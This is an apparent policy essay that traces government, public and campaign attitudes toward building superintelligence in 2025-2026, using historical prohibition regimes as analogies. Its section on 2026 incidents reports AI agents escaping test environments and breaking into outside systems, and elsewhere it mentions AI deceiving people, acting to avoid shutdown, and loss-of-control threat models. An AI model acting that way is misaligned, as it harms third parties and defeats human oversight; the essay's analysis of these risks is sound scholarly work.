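In January 2025 President Trump signed an order making it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The federal government has since become a large customer of the industry as well as its promoter. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the Energy Department picked four of its sites where private companies could build AI data centres. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one AI system for research (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order describes the country as being in "a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). A month later Trump ordered the Justice Department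 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Official worry about frontier AI grew in 2026, but official support continued. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June, Trump credited America's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation". The order also addressed what the newest models could do to computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and directs agencies to strengthen federal systems. The order also led to a voluntary scheme under which officials can examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing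 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Over the summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, and by September the heads of some leading companies were calling for slower development. Trump refused, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can already deal with people who misuse the technology, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

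On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are to review the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White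 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

After signing the accord, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are commitments to develop frontier AI carefully, and they presuppose that the companies will keep developing it. The president also signed the accord alongside the companies' executives, which suggests that he did not want to distance himself from the industry.

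A second document of 29 September, an executive order, makes it harder to tell what the American government thinks of superintelligence. It directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. The federal centre that tests AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton said its purpose was to ensure that "we stay the leaders in superintelligence", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He may have meant AI that far exceeds human abilities, or simply AI. Such statements are good evidence that the government supports the industry, but poor evidence of its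 views on AI that far exceeds human abilities.

The Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the warning was about how companies behave while they build frontier AI, and Clayton's view of the alternative was that "the risk of not being first is high".

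On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in China, Trump said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that the two of them would set "joint guardrails", without giving details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. In the same briefing, however, he urged towns to accept data centres in return for payment and announced penalties for American companies that build them abroad. The penalties suggest that his government still considers frontier AI development legitimate, since they discourage companies from moving it out of the country.

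### China, the EU and the UK

Since 2017, the Chinese government has aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. A state-backed fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) invests in AI companies, and cities such as Shanghai give developers vouchers for computing time.

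Chinese officials have also acknowledged frontier risks for some time. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control as a danger of AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese leaders have generally presented such risks as a reason to manage AI as it advances. They do not appear to have named a level of capability that developers should never reach, and their main plans neither adopt superintelligence as a national goal nor reject it.

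The European Commission has worried that too little frontier AI development happens in Europe. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €200 billion. Of this, €20 billion is for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European developers could train very large models. The EU regulates such models closely, but neither the Commission nor the member states collectively seem to have rejected the pursuit of superintelligence.

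Britain has few frontier developers of its own apart from Google DeepMind, and its government has tried to attract more. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to expand public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030 and to create zones where data centres get planning permission and electricity faster. It has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a press conference that "we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence" (LBC, *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*). He wanted humans to stay in charge of the machines and thought Britain's cyber defences would probably be breached, but he did not suggest stopping short of superintelligence. A month earlier the government had told more than 70 parliamentarians who wanted a ban on superintelligence that a ban was not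 the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Conditions on a lawful business

Regulation allows an activity to continue if people follow the rules, whereas prohibition bans the activity itself. A company that meets every legal requirement for frontier AI may keep building it, but a heroin dealer has no legal way to keep dealing.

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the Western laws. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and imposes extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations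 and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

Withdrawal is a severe power, but it applies to a particular model that has broken the rules or raised serious concerns. The company may fix the problem or train another model. European legislators chose not to prohibit frontier models, although the Act bans some other kinds of AI outright, including social scoring and most systems that infer employees' emotions at work.

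California's frontier law, which took effect in January 2026, regulates frontier development and also prepares state support for AI research. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each violation carries a civil fine of up to $1 million. The law also begins the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research.

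New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office within the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original version would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that clause. Illinois's frontier law also imposes duties on development but leaves it lawful.

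Stricter rules may follow. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. It also describes an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national rules and treat AI that trains its own successors as a separate category of catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Wiblin thinks a strong AI law could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass but probably not the 67 needed to override Trump's veto. He expects more support for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports and "kill switches". Requiring a kill switch would restrict companies heavily but still let them run their models.

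A stage-one activity can still have many rules, as privateering did. Privateers needed a government commission, called a letter of marque. Under the American law of 1812, a ship's owner had to post a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 if the crew exceeded 150 men. The captain had to keep a journal and hand it to customs officers on his return. A court had to approve each capture before the crew could profit from it, and the president could revoke the commission at will. Frontier AI laws have rough equivalents in their fines, incident reports and outside evaluators. They are looser in that an American or European company generally needs no permission before it trains a frontier model, whereas a privateer needed his commission before he attacked anyone.

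Governments also used letters of marque to distinguish their own raiders from everyone else's, and American chip policy draws a similar line. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Four days later the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American government is objecting to Chinese companies having frontier AI, rather than to frontier AI itself.

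Regulation can still come before a ban. In 1788, with the abolition campaign under way, Parliament limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry for its tonnage and required a surgeon on board to record deaths. The limits responded to outrage, but some abolitionists disliked them because they kept the trade lawful. Parliament banned the trade 19 years later.

### Companies that name superintelligence as their goal

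Frontier companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". That summer, Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told his company's annual conference in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

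Some of the people developing frontier AI are now uneasy about it. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he warned that humanity could lose control of it and urged the industry to stop assuming it was inevitable. Investors seem less troubled. They valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public the same month, according to Hashim and colleagues. That valuation reflects the company's expected earnings, and few investors would have paid the price if they thought governments were about to outlaw its main business. The South Sea Company, which received Britain's slave-supply contract in 1713, also had publicly traded shares.

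How governments have responded to these declarations is better evidence of their views on superintelligence than their own vague use of the word. The Defense Department announced OpenAI's contract within a week of Altman's essay, and a year later Trump signed the accord with both OpenAI and Meta. The Pentagon was buying AI tools, not superintelligence, and a customer doesn't have to endorse everything a supplier does. But a government that found the pursuit of superintelligence intolerable would probably ask its suppliers to give it up, or at least to stop advertising it, and none seems to have done so.

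### Warnings about loss of control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave probably the gravest warning yet from a head of government. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He said nations must "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always retain control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

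Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute's experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

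Burnham's principle and the institute's letter together come close to an argument for a moratorium. If humans must always retain control, and nobody can show that they would retain it over much more capable systems, then developers should not build such systems until someone can. A law that required this evidence before training, even if it were called a safety standard, would prohibit the next big step in AI until the evidence existed.

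Burnham did not draw that conclusion. He asked for international agreement on four "guardrails": that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks, that independent experts check their work, and that the public benefits. He offered the companies the institute's help in evaluating their models. He also cited another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and for defences against cyberattacks, including ones that use AI. All of this assumes that frontier companies will continue and that the British government will work with them.

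According to a commentary in The Jakarta Post, AI safety is moving from technology policy into national security, which makes governments more willing to impose restrictions despite the economic cost. That is plausible, and the wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that Burnham described gives them a reason to do so. But national security can also be a reason to build faster, and Clayton and Bessent both used it as one. Governments have also often kept dangerous weapons because their rivals had them.

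Governments still sponsor frontier AI openly, so these warnings do not amount to delegitimation. Trump, Xi and Burnham have all spoken of keeping AI safe or under human control, but none has cancelled a programme, ended a contract or apologized for supporting the industry. When Burnham, the British prime minister, gave his warning in late 2026, he still felt he had to assure the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

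## Who calls superintelligence an evil, and how widely is that accepted?

Scientists, clergy, retired officials and some AI company employees now publicly condemn attempts to build superintelligence, though most object only to building it too soon. Large majorities of Americans agree that companies should wait to build it until they can control it, and about half of adults in six Western countries would pause work on more powerful AI of any kind. Support for a ban drops sharply when a pollster also offers strict regulation as an option. The first half of Nadelmann's second stage, in which critics redefine an activity as an evil, has clearly begun for superintelligence but is some way from complete.

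### From a technical worry to a public demand

For decades, a few researchers treated losing control of very intelligent machines as a problem they hoped to solve, and accused nobody of wrongdoing. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the danger to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he too treated control mainly as a problem for researchers to solve in time.

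In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the more than 33,700 signers as experts, although members of the public could sign too. The pause never happened, as Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) points out. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

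That May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it without embarrassment, and did, because it described a risk without any accusation about who was causing it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argued against building superintelligence. They argued that engineers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, so nobody designs its goals or can reliably inspect them. In their view, a superintelligence trained this way would probably have goals nobody intended and little reason to leave people the resources they need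 to live. They argued that people would lose any conflict with it and have no chance to learn from the mistake.

The dispute depends largely on whether methods that make today's systems behave well would still work on far more capable ones. Many critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book expect developers to find and fix failures gradually as systems improve. Yudkowsky and Soares think the decisive failure would appear only once a system was strong enough to overpower humanity. If they are right, their objection is moral as well as technical, because a company that tries to build superintelligence is endangering billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

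The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence a month later. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, although the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries a March 2026 date. The signers call for a ban on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

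Under the second condition, the ban would stay in place until the public accepted the project, even if every scientist agreed that a company could control its superintelligence. The 2023 letter also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, but it did not make public consent a condition for resuming work.

The Future of Life Institute uses two definitions of the superintelligence it wants to prohibit. Its press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* says AI that "significantly" outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Developers might reach the first threshold well before the second, so two people could sign the same statement with rather different systems in mind.

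The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the signers to mean that nobody should, under present conditions, do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought it was worth establishing that many people believe this, even without a specific policy. The institute likewise says in its preamble that it wants to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Campaigners at stage two need this kind of common knowledge because people are more willing to condemn an established business when they know others will too.

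The Statement had more than 30,000 signatures within days. The total later passed 71,000, according to the Future of Life Institute, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō. By comparison, about 390,000 people in Britain signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade in 1792 alone, when the country's population was a small fraction of the number of people who can now sign an online statement.

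### Scientists, clergy and insiders

Nadelmann names international legal scholars and religious groups among the moral entrepreneurs of stage two. Religious leaders signed the Statement, including Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, and the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, but the press release names no legal scholar among its notable signatories. The shortage of lawyers may help explain the Statement's loose definition of superintelligence. Critics of privateering could rely on a settled law of piracy, but nobody has yet supplied an equivalent for superintelligence.

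Scientists have the most prominent role instead. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that made modern AI possible, signed, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Signers from politics and the armed forces include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two conservative broadcasters who disagree with Rice on most other issues, also signed.

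The press release's total of five Nobel laureates includes Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when the organisation, rather than Fihn herself, won the 2017 Peace Prize for its work towards a treaty banning those weapons. Her experience of that campaign may be more useful to a prohibition movement than the support of another physics laureate.

Warnings also come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon quit as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance of this within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Insiders also strengthened the case against the slave trade. In 1788, John Newton, a former slave-ship captain turned clergyman, and Alexander Falconbridge, a former slave-ship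 surgeon, published accounts of what they had seen.

Newton and Falconbridge described things that had already happened, and Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved himself, published his autobiography the following year. Superintelligence has no victims who could testify. Its critics ask the public to condemn something based on a forecast, so they depend heavily on the forecasters' authority. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that norms spread best when a short chain of causes links an act to bodily harm, a norm against superintelligence is at a disadvantage. The harm would be as grave as any, but the chain is long and most of it has yet to happen.

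### Dangerous, reckless or wrong

Critics of superintelligence make three different claims, which newspapers often report as one. The mildest is that superintelligence would be dangerous. The second is that building it with present knowledge and safeguards is reckless. The third is that building it would be wrong in itself, however carefully done. A person can accept the first claim and still want to build superintelligence, as did the company heads who signed the extinction statement. Some of them argue that others will build it anyway, so careful developers should build it first.

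| Who | Dangerous? | Reckless to build now? | Wrong in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the 2023 extinction statement | Yes | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | He wants a slower pace | Not claimed |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Yes, for everyone | Not claimed |
| Signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | A few come close |

The text of the Statement makes only the second claim, since it sets conditions for lifting the ban, which implies that they might be met. Bengio describes the research needed to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Kim objects to racing ahead without "morally informed parameters", which also leaves room to proceed with them.

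Moore comes closest to the third claim. In the press release he calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". But he also describes them as machines that nobody knows how to control, so he might accept them if somebody learned how. Robinson fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity", an objection that a proof of safety might not answer. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could ever satisfy the Statement's first condition, and the ban would be permanent.

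Russell, by contrast, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because aircraft makers must also show that a design is safe before it carries passengers. But no developer can currently meet the Statement's safety standard, and the Statement also requires public consent, which isn't a safety measure. While both conditions remain unmet, the proposal would work as a moratorium.

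The second claim may be enough for Nadelmann's purposes. Most people think drunk driving is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and they can support a law against it without disapproving of cars. Similarly, a public that considered every present attempt at superintelligence an outrage could support criminal penalties without thinking that such a machine must never exist. However, a conditional objection is easier to weaken. A company could announce better safety methods and claim that the condition no longer applied, which a slave trader could not do.

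The best-known appeals from inside the industry do not make even the second claim. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, employees asked for slower development, not a ban. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman and Musk agreed with him about the pace, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). All three run companies that are still developing frontier AI. Their statements are evidence that the danger is now respectable to discuss, but they are not admissions that the work is wrong.

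### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such systems, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during tests.

These incidents gave critics real events to cite. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes the possibility of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot", which implies that there has already been one. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the industry's own warnings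 as grounds for federal action, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

European Commission President von der Leyen also took up the subject in her annual speech that month, saying that if the technology's developers are clear, "we should be too". The Romanian Digi24 report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* presents this as joining the calls for a pause. Her quoted words are vaguer than that, and she went on to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts.

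The incidents bear more directly on frontier AI than on superintelligence, because they involved existing systems that leading developers could not always contain. One can reasonably infer that the same companies would struggle to contain a much more capable system. But one can also conclude, as Trump and the companies did in their September accord, that the companies need better test environments and outside auditors.

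Americans' general attitudes to AI were steady before the public learned of the Hugging Face intrusion and changed little afterwards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 39 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, statistically unchanged from the spring. Most of its interviews, which ran from 16 June to 19 July, took place before the intrusion became public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

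Neither question was about losing control, so opinion on that may have shifted more. There is some sign of this in Britain, where almost a quarter of the adults Opinium polled for LBC in September said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. Most had cut down rather than quit, and self-reported habits are not always reliable. Still, the incidents seem to have changed what politicians and journalists argued about more than how people felt about AI in general.

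### What the public thinks

Few polls cover superintelligence itself, and those that do are mainly American. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement, is a poll of 2,000 adults by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. It ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" on virtually all cognitive tasks. It also told them that many researchers think the step from expert-level AI to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, that supporters promise enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

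When the firm asked how such AI should be developed, 30 per cent of respondents said it never should be. Another 34 per cent would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Sixteen per cent were content for it to be developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and most of the rest were ambivalent. The 30 per cent figure is the polls' closest measure of how many people think superintelligence is wrong in itself, although some of those respondents may only doubt that anyone could make it safe.

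The institute's press release combines the first two groups and describes all 64 per cent as wanting scientific agreement first, which understates the outright opposition. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, exaggerates in the other direction when he claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got that number by subtracting the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible, but the remainder includes people who were unsure and people who would let companies carry on as usual.

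Later surveys also found majorities against building superintelligence under present conditions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in late September 2026, about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That figure is probably inflated, because respondents only had to agree or disagree with a sensible-sounding condition and heard no argument against it.

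The best evidence for other countries is a poll that the British firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, it covered more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public First asked about more powerful AI in general, as did Quinnipiac, Opinium and the AI Policy Institute in their questions about how development should proceed.

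| Poll (2026) | Stop, ban or pause | Milder restriction | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, six countries, September | 45–51% pause | Not offered | 31–40% |
| Quinnipiac, United States, September | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety | 47% slow down | At most 23% |
| AI Policy Institute, United States, June: ban or standards | 21% ban | 66% mandatory standards | Not offered |
| AI Policy Institute, United States, June: ban or no regulation | 63% ban | Not offered | 17% |

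When the AI Policy Institute offered the same respondents mandatory standards as an alternative, support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent. The ban was temporary and covered any system more powerful than today's, so it would have stopped frontier development as well as superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. British opinion may be somewhat firmer. In the Opinium poll, 37 per cent wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop developing them altogether.

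Democrats and Republicans differ little on control of AI but more on the speed of its development. The AI Policy Institute found them within a point of each other on waiting for proof of control. In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published in October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans. The overall figure was 49 per cent in the 2023 AIMS survey, but the two polls used different methods, so the comparison is only a rough indication of a rise.

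It is harder to tell how much people care. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports on a survey of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. People who really expected to die would presumably rank it higher, so some may have been expressing unease rather than a considered forecast. The survey predates the summer's incidents, which may have made AI more important to voters.

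People can dislike an industry without wanting to outlaw it. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 52 per cent for arms manufacturers. Tobacco and gambling companies are the least popular of all, yet both have long remained legal.

### The case against the condemnation

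Opponents of a ban point first to the benefits people would lose. According to the AI Policy Institute, sceptics of regulation argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to medical and legal expertise, and that early rules would sacrifice some of those gains. A superintelligence could presumably do far more, so delay might mean that people die of diseases it would have cured. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 67 per cent of American respondents considered solving all major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which means that many of those who wanted to wait also recognised the possible benefits.

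Supporters of the Statement reply that specialized, controllable tools could provide most of these benefits. Moore and the historian Yuval Noah Harari call superintelligence "completely unnecessary" for this reason. They may be right about many diseases, but nobody knows the limits of such tools.

The argument about rivals, which Trump has used against a slowdown, has more political weight. Mindplex argues that research would move abroad, that China would get a monopoly, and that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". On this view, the only defence against a bad superintelligence is a good one. The argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a worldwide ban. It also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first could control it. Hinton and Bengio doubt this, and if they are right, a country would gain nothing by building it first.

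Public opinion on this trade-off is divided. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Politico poll, 53 per cent of Britons and Canadians would accept falling behind other countries if it made AI development safer, but nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. In a March survey of 1,000 American voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), 43 per cent thought light regulation was the bigger risk, while 33 per cent thought the bigger risk was strict rules that might let China lead.

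Mindplex also objects on moral grounds. It describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and concludes that a ban would be wrong even if it could work. Few people appear to hold this view, as the essay admits. But it directly opposes the claim that superintelligence is wrong in itself, and no evidence about safety would settle the disagreement.

Others doubt that the danger is real. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by ordinary means. They also argued that drastic restrictions would do harm by concentrating AI in a few hands and making society less resilient. The 2026 incidents, which happened after they wrote, count somewhat against their confidence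 in ordinary controls but do not refute their argument, since the companies eventually stopped the agents.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, thinks the Politico results fit the pattern of earlier technology panics. According to Magyar Nemzet, he believes people's fear of AI exceeds their experience of it, because a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used it and had mostly heard about future risks. The YouGov survey is some evidence for this view. Daily users were the only group of Britons more likely to view AI companies favourably than unfavourably, while 76 per cent of non-users viewed them unfavourably. But people who fear AI may also avoid it, as some Opinium respondents said they had begun to do.

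Bryson Gillette's results point the other way. Among Americans who knew most about what current AI can do, 72 per cent thought that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least. Even this is an imperfect test of whether knowledge makes people more afraid. To score well, respondents had to know that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who had followed the critics' warnings would have been more likely to know this.

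## Who is campaigning for a worldwide ban, and how have states answered?

A few nonprofits are campaigning for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers have asked their government to negotiate one. A larger group of British lawmakers has signed a statement from the same campaign that asks for binding regulation rather than a ban. Governments have responded with talks about AI risks and a planned channel for reporting incidents. The campaign fits Nadelmann's third stage, but the United States, China and Britain have not joined it.

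### The campaigners

In stage three, campaigners press every state to criminalize an activity and to sign a treaty against it. The best-known campaign, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, is one of the vaguest by that standard. It calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify who should enact it or mention a treaty. Its influence comes from its famous signatories and the tens of thousands of others who signed.

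The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and Soares lead, has drafted a full treaty so that governments have a text ready if they ever want one.

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023. The group organizes volunteers to protest outside AI companies' offices and at international summits. It wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. This pause would stop frontier development as well as work on superintelligence.

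The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader but less radical. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments but offers examples, such as bans on AI controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Most of the examples would outlaw a particular use or behaviour, so companies could agree to them and still try to build superintelligence.

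ControlAI, a London nonprofit, works mainly by persuading lawmakers in private meetings. Since November 2024, it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, as well as the British prime minister's office. It also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. British subscribers have sent lawmakers over 10,000 emails, but by the post's estimate these brought in only five to ten signatures, and most signatures came from the meetings.

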